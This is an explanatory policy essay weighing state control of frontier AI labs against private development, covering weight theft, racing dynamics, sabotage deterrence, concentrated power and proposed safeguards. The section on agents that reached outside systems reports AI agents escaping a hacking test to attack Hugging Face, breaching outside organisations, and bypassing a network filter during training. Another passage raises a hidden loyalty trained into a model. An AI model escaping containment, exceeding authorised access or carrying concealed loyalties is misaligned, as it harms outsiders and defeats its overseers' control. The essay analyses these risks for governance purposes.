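A government that took over a lab for safety's sake, and managed to keep its staff, could still reduce some risks while raising others. It might guard a model well against thieves but frighten a rival into attacking, or keep its AI under control but use it against its own citizens. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as safer than today's light-touch approach only in that fewer criminals and terrorists would get hold of dangerous models. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as equally high under both, and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher under the national project. These are judgements about scenarios that nobody has seen. There is better evidence on how well companies and governments keep secrets.

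### Who would guard the weights better

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has defined five levels of security for AI labs. A lab at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but keeping out a foreign state takes the fourth or fifth. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third level. Labs have had two years to improve since then, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, still thought it "entirely possible" that China was stealing American models' weights.

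The best argument for state control is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* reports RAND's view that labs may be unable to keep out a determined foreign government without help. Intelligence agencies know how foreign hackers work and can vet employees far more thoroughly than a company can.

Governments have lost some of their most valuable secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied an American design. In 2015 the US government's personnel office admitted that hackers, probably Chinese, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. The next year a group called the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and North Korean hackers used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.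 A CIA employee took much of the CIA's own collection of hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published in 2017. An internal review concluded that if a foreign state had taken the tools and not published them, the CIA might never have noticed.

The NSA case is the closest parallel to a theft of model weights, because the stolen goods were hacking tools that anyone could copy and use. It shows that a secret isn't safe just because a state owns it, but it doesn't prove that agencies are worse than labs at security. Agencies attract better attackers, and a lab might also fail to notice a theft.

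A single project would at least give thieves fewer targets. If each of five labs has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. By this measure, a single project would be safer unless its own risk was more than four times that of one lab. If the government instead helped all five labs halve their risk, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 23%.

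These numbers are made up, and *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, gives reasons to think that the single project's risk would be higher than an ordinary lab's. The paper predicts that a single project would provoke earlier and more determined attacks. A large enough project might also have as many employees and buildings to protect as the separate labs had. A single project would therefore probably do more to keep weights from criminals than from China, which could put more effort into stealing them.

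The paper finds no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several private projects. It could provide the security itself or set a strict standard and make companies pay to meet it. Belfield suggests that an effective penalty would be to stop companies that break the rules from accumulating advanced chips. The evidence on theft is therefore a good argument for government help but a much weaker one for government ownership.

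### Agents that reached outside systems

Companies have also had trouble containing their models. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out that its agents were probably responsible until four days later. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

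OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training, and the company paused most work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

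These pauses are evidence that a private lab will sometimes give up time and money for safety. But the companies paused only after their agents had harmed outsiders, and each decided for itself when to resume. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls the tests behind such incidents "near-wanton", although it prefers voluntary agreements to new rules from slow-moving agencies.

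A state project could run its tests in a data centre with no internet connection, which would have made the attack on Hugging Face much harder. A private lab could do the same, and a law could require it to. Isolation can also fail, as it did when the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet.

Government laboratories have had containment failures too. In 2015 the Pentagon learned that an army site in Utah had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories for more than a decade. Staff thought they had killed the spores, and their tests had failed to find the survivors. A private laboratory that received a sample discovered the mistake. As with Hugging Face, someone outside the organisation raised the alarm. A classified AI project would have fewer outsiders able to do this.

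### One race at home, another abroad

Labs take risks partly because they rush to release models, and merging the labs would remove most of that rush. Forethought doubts that the benefit would be large. Teams inside a single project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate labs. Competition also gives labs some reason to expose each other's faults and publish safety research.

Merging the American labs could also give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time for safety work. Berg and Ho expected pooling the companies' machines to gain a year. Added to jhallard's estimate of a seven-month lead in early 2026, that would make 19 months. But China might merge its own labs in response, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy might slow the American project. And a president who had justified the project as a way to beat China might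 find it politically hard to use the lead for a pause.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a national race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would defeat itself. Their argument goes like this:

1. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
2. If it would, a rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its survival. It would have good reason to steal the results or attack the project.
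3. An AI that could defeat a superpower would be disastrous to lose control of. It would probably also have improved so fast that nobody had time to develop ways to control it.
4. Even if control held, the few people in charge could dominate their own country as well as its enemies.
5. The assumptions that justify the race therefore also make it extremely dangerous.

Better security doesn't remove the danger in the second step. Chinese spies who get into the project let China keep up, but keeping them out gives China more reason to attack before the project finishes.

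Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected the other to. They illustrate this with a simple game, in which higher numbers are better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *q* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back has an expected value of 10*q* for the United States, while racing has an expected value of 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, so the United States would need only slight trust in China to choose it.

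This result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to think that China was more likely than not to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the United States should race whatever China did. Someone like Aschenbrenner, who thinks an American victory would protect democracy, could accept the game's structure but reject the value of 2. The game clarifies this disagreement but provides no evidence about which value is right.

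Trust would also require each side to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* argues that inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but could see nothing in a data centre that would distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

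*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which fits Chan's testimony to Congress. It also notes that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could easily misjudge the other. The United States made such a mistake with the Manhattan Project, which it began largely out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued.

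### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect a national project to provoke China, but think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it controls the AI or loses control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this wouldn't start one.

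A rival would begin with spying and then secretly corrupt the training run, perhaps through a bribed employee. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, first with cyberattacks and eventually with missiles. Burying the data centre would help little. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could get in during construction.

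Governments have sometimes sabotaged a rival's most dangerous project, but a government that started one could reasonably hope to avoid sabotage. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Stuxnet damaged Iran's enrichment equipment. However, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and then let China test a bomb in 1964.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that deterrence of this kind could lead to war. If AI projects became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only credible threat left. Barnett and Scher add that deterrence needs security tight enough to keep out terrorists but loose enough for rival states to spy on AI projects and sabotage them. Protecting the weights therefore conflicts with keeping the peace, because if a state project became secure against theft, China could stop it only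 by force.

A private lab might provoke China too, particularly if China expected the US government to take over the lab in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the companies' efforts as several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. A declared state project is probably more provocative because its purpose is clearer. These arguments rest on scenarios, however, and nobody knows how the Chinese government would respond.

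### What sole control would allow

A government with sole control of the most capable AI could read every message it intercepted, whereas human analysts can read only a few. It could also break into most computers, at home or abroad, and replace police, soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. An AI that always obeyed its operators would have carried out the order. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a superintelligent AI would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and that designers in a hurry might not manage to build one that does.

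A company has no police or army, and a government can arrest its executives. But a company could still hack its opponents, buy political influence or make the state depend on its products. Most worryingly, it could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the armed forces later install. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't be in the hands of oligarchs.

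His case would be strongest if one company pulled far ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to succeed, public or private, effectively becomes a world government. For now, no company is that far ahead. Zvi reports that OpenAI's new model matched Anthropic's on one broad index of capability in November.

| Check | On a government with sole control | On a company |
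|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can rule against it, but slowly, and only on what they learn about | Can fine it, stop its conduct or jail its managers |
| Legislature | Controls the money, but may know little about a secret project | Can regulate it or break it up |
| Elections | Voters can remove its leaders every few years | Voters can only elect politicians who will regulate it |
| Rivals | None at home | Other labs can take its customers and expose its faults |
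| Shareholders | None | Can replace the directors, unless a founder holds most of the votes |
| Staff | Can resign, but may go to prison for leaking secrets | Can resign, speak out or join a competitor |

Unlike a company, a government faces elections, but secrecy weakens most of the checks on it. From 2006 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk with the approval of a secret court. The public learned the details only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, broke the law by leaking them. Two years later an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. Secrecy also kept Harry Truman, as vice president, from knowing what the Manhattan Project was building until Roosevelt died and Truman had to decide what to do with it.

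Checks on companies fail too. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff got him back. Staff will have less influence over any employer, public or private, as AI does more of their work.

The government is the strongest check on a lab. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline with one letter, and no American institution could shut down a president's own AI project as quickly. That is a good reason to keep the organisation that builds frontier AI separate from the one that supervises it. Supervision depends on the government knowing what the labs have built, including models they use only internally.

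For similar reasons, Forethought tentatively thinks that centralising Western development would do more harm than good. It stresses that this view could easily be wrong, for example if only a single project could protect its weights, or if regulation failed to slow competing labs. *ai centralization and the one ring* argues a deliberately one-sided case against concentrated power, but concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

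One compromise would limit a central project to pre-training and safety testing, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies. The companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them. But Forethought itself asks what would stop a central project from ignoring such limits once it was powerful enough. Another option is for several governments to run the project and monitor one another. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option but presents most of the work as unfinished.

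### Safeguards for a state project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes seven safeguards that would apply if the US government took over development. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether it should. Most of the safeguards would suit a private lab equally well.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Could the law require it of private labs? |
|---|---|---|
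| Reporting | Staff report on a schedule, after big increases in compute, and when a model shows a listed capability | Yes |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run | Yes |
| Expert board | Technical experts can forbid a training run or an internal use | Yes, through a regulator with the same power |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety methods, and another estimates the danger | Yes |
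| Crisis planning | A separate office follows rivals' progress and plans for theft, threats of war or a coup | No, but a government can do this without building AI |
| Treaty verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an AI treaty | No, but again a government can do this anyway |
| Limits on automated research | The board caps how much AI may speed up the project's own research | Yes |

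The pause rules are modeled on Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. An engineer who feared that a model was escaping could stop its training at once, but would need approval from increasingly senior people to keep it stopped. The team would also need the board's approval before training, post-training, internal use, and any new access for the model. Each time, it would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. American nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designer to show that a large-scale core meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years.

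Nobody can yet make such a case for AI much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would therefore delay the project, perhaps for a long time. A government that took over the labs to beat China would be under great pressure to drop the rules.

She sees one clear advantage in a single project. It could set one threshold for stopping without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. Anthropic's safety policy has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor does so. But a law could also set one threshold for every American lab. Foreign competitors would remain under either approach.

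Some of these safeguards may soon apply to private labs. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" could win enough votes in the new Congress to override a veto. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revised FRONTIER Act covers the danger of AI that trains its own successors, and that California's proposals include independent monitors for the labs.

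It may be harder to impose the same rules on a state project, because the government would be supervising itself. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The government's nuclear weapons plants had no outside safety board until 1988. The next year the FBI raided one of them, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, over environmental crimes, and the company that ran it for the Energy Department later pleaded guilty. The board can inspect the plants and make recommendations, but the department can still reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give an AI board veto power.
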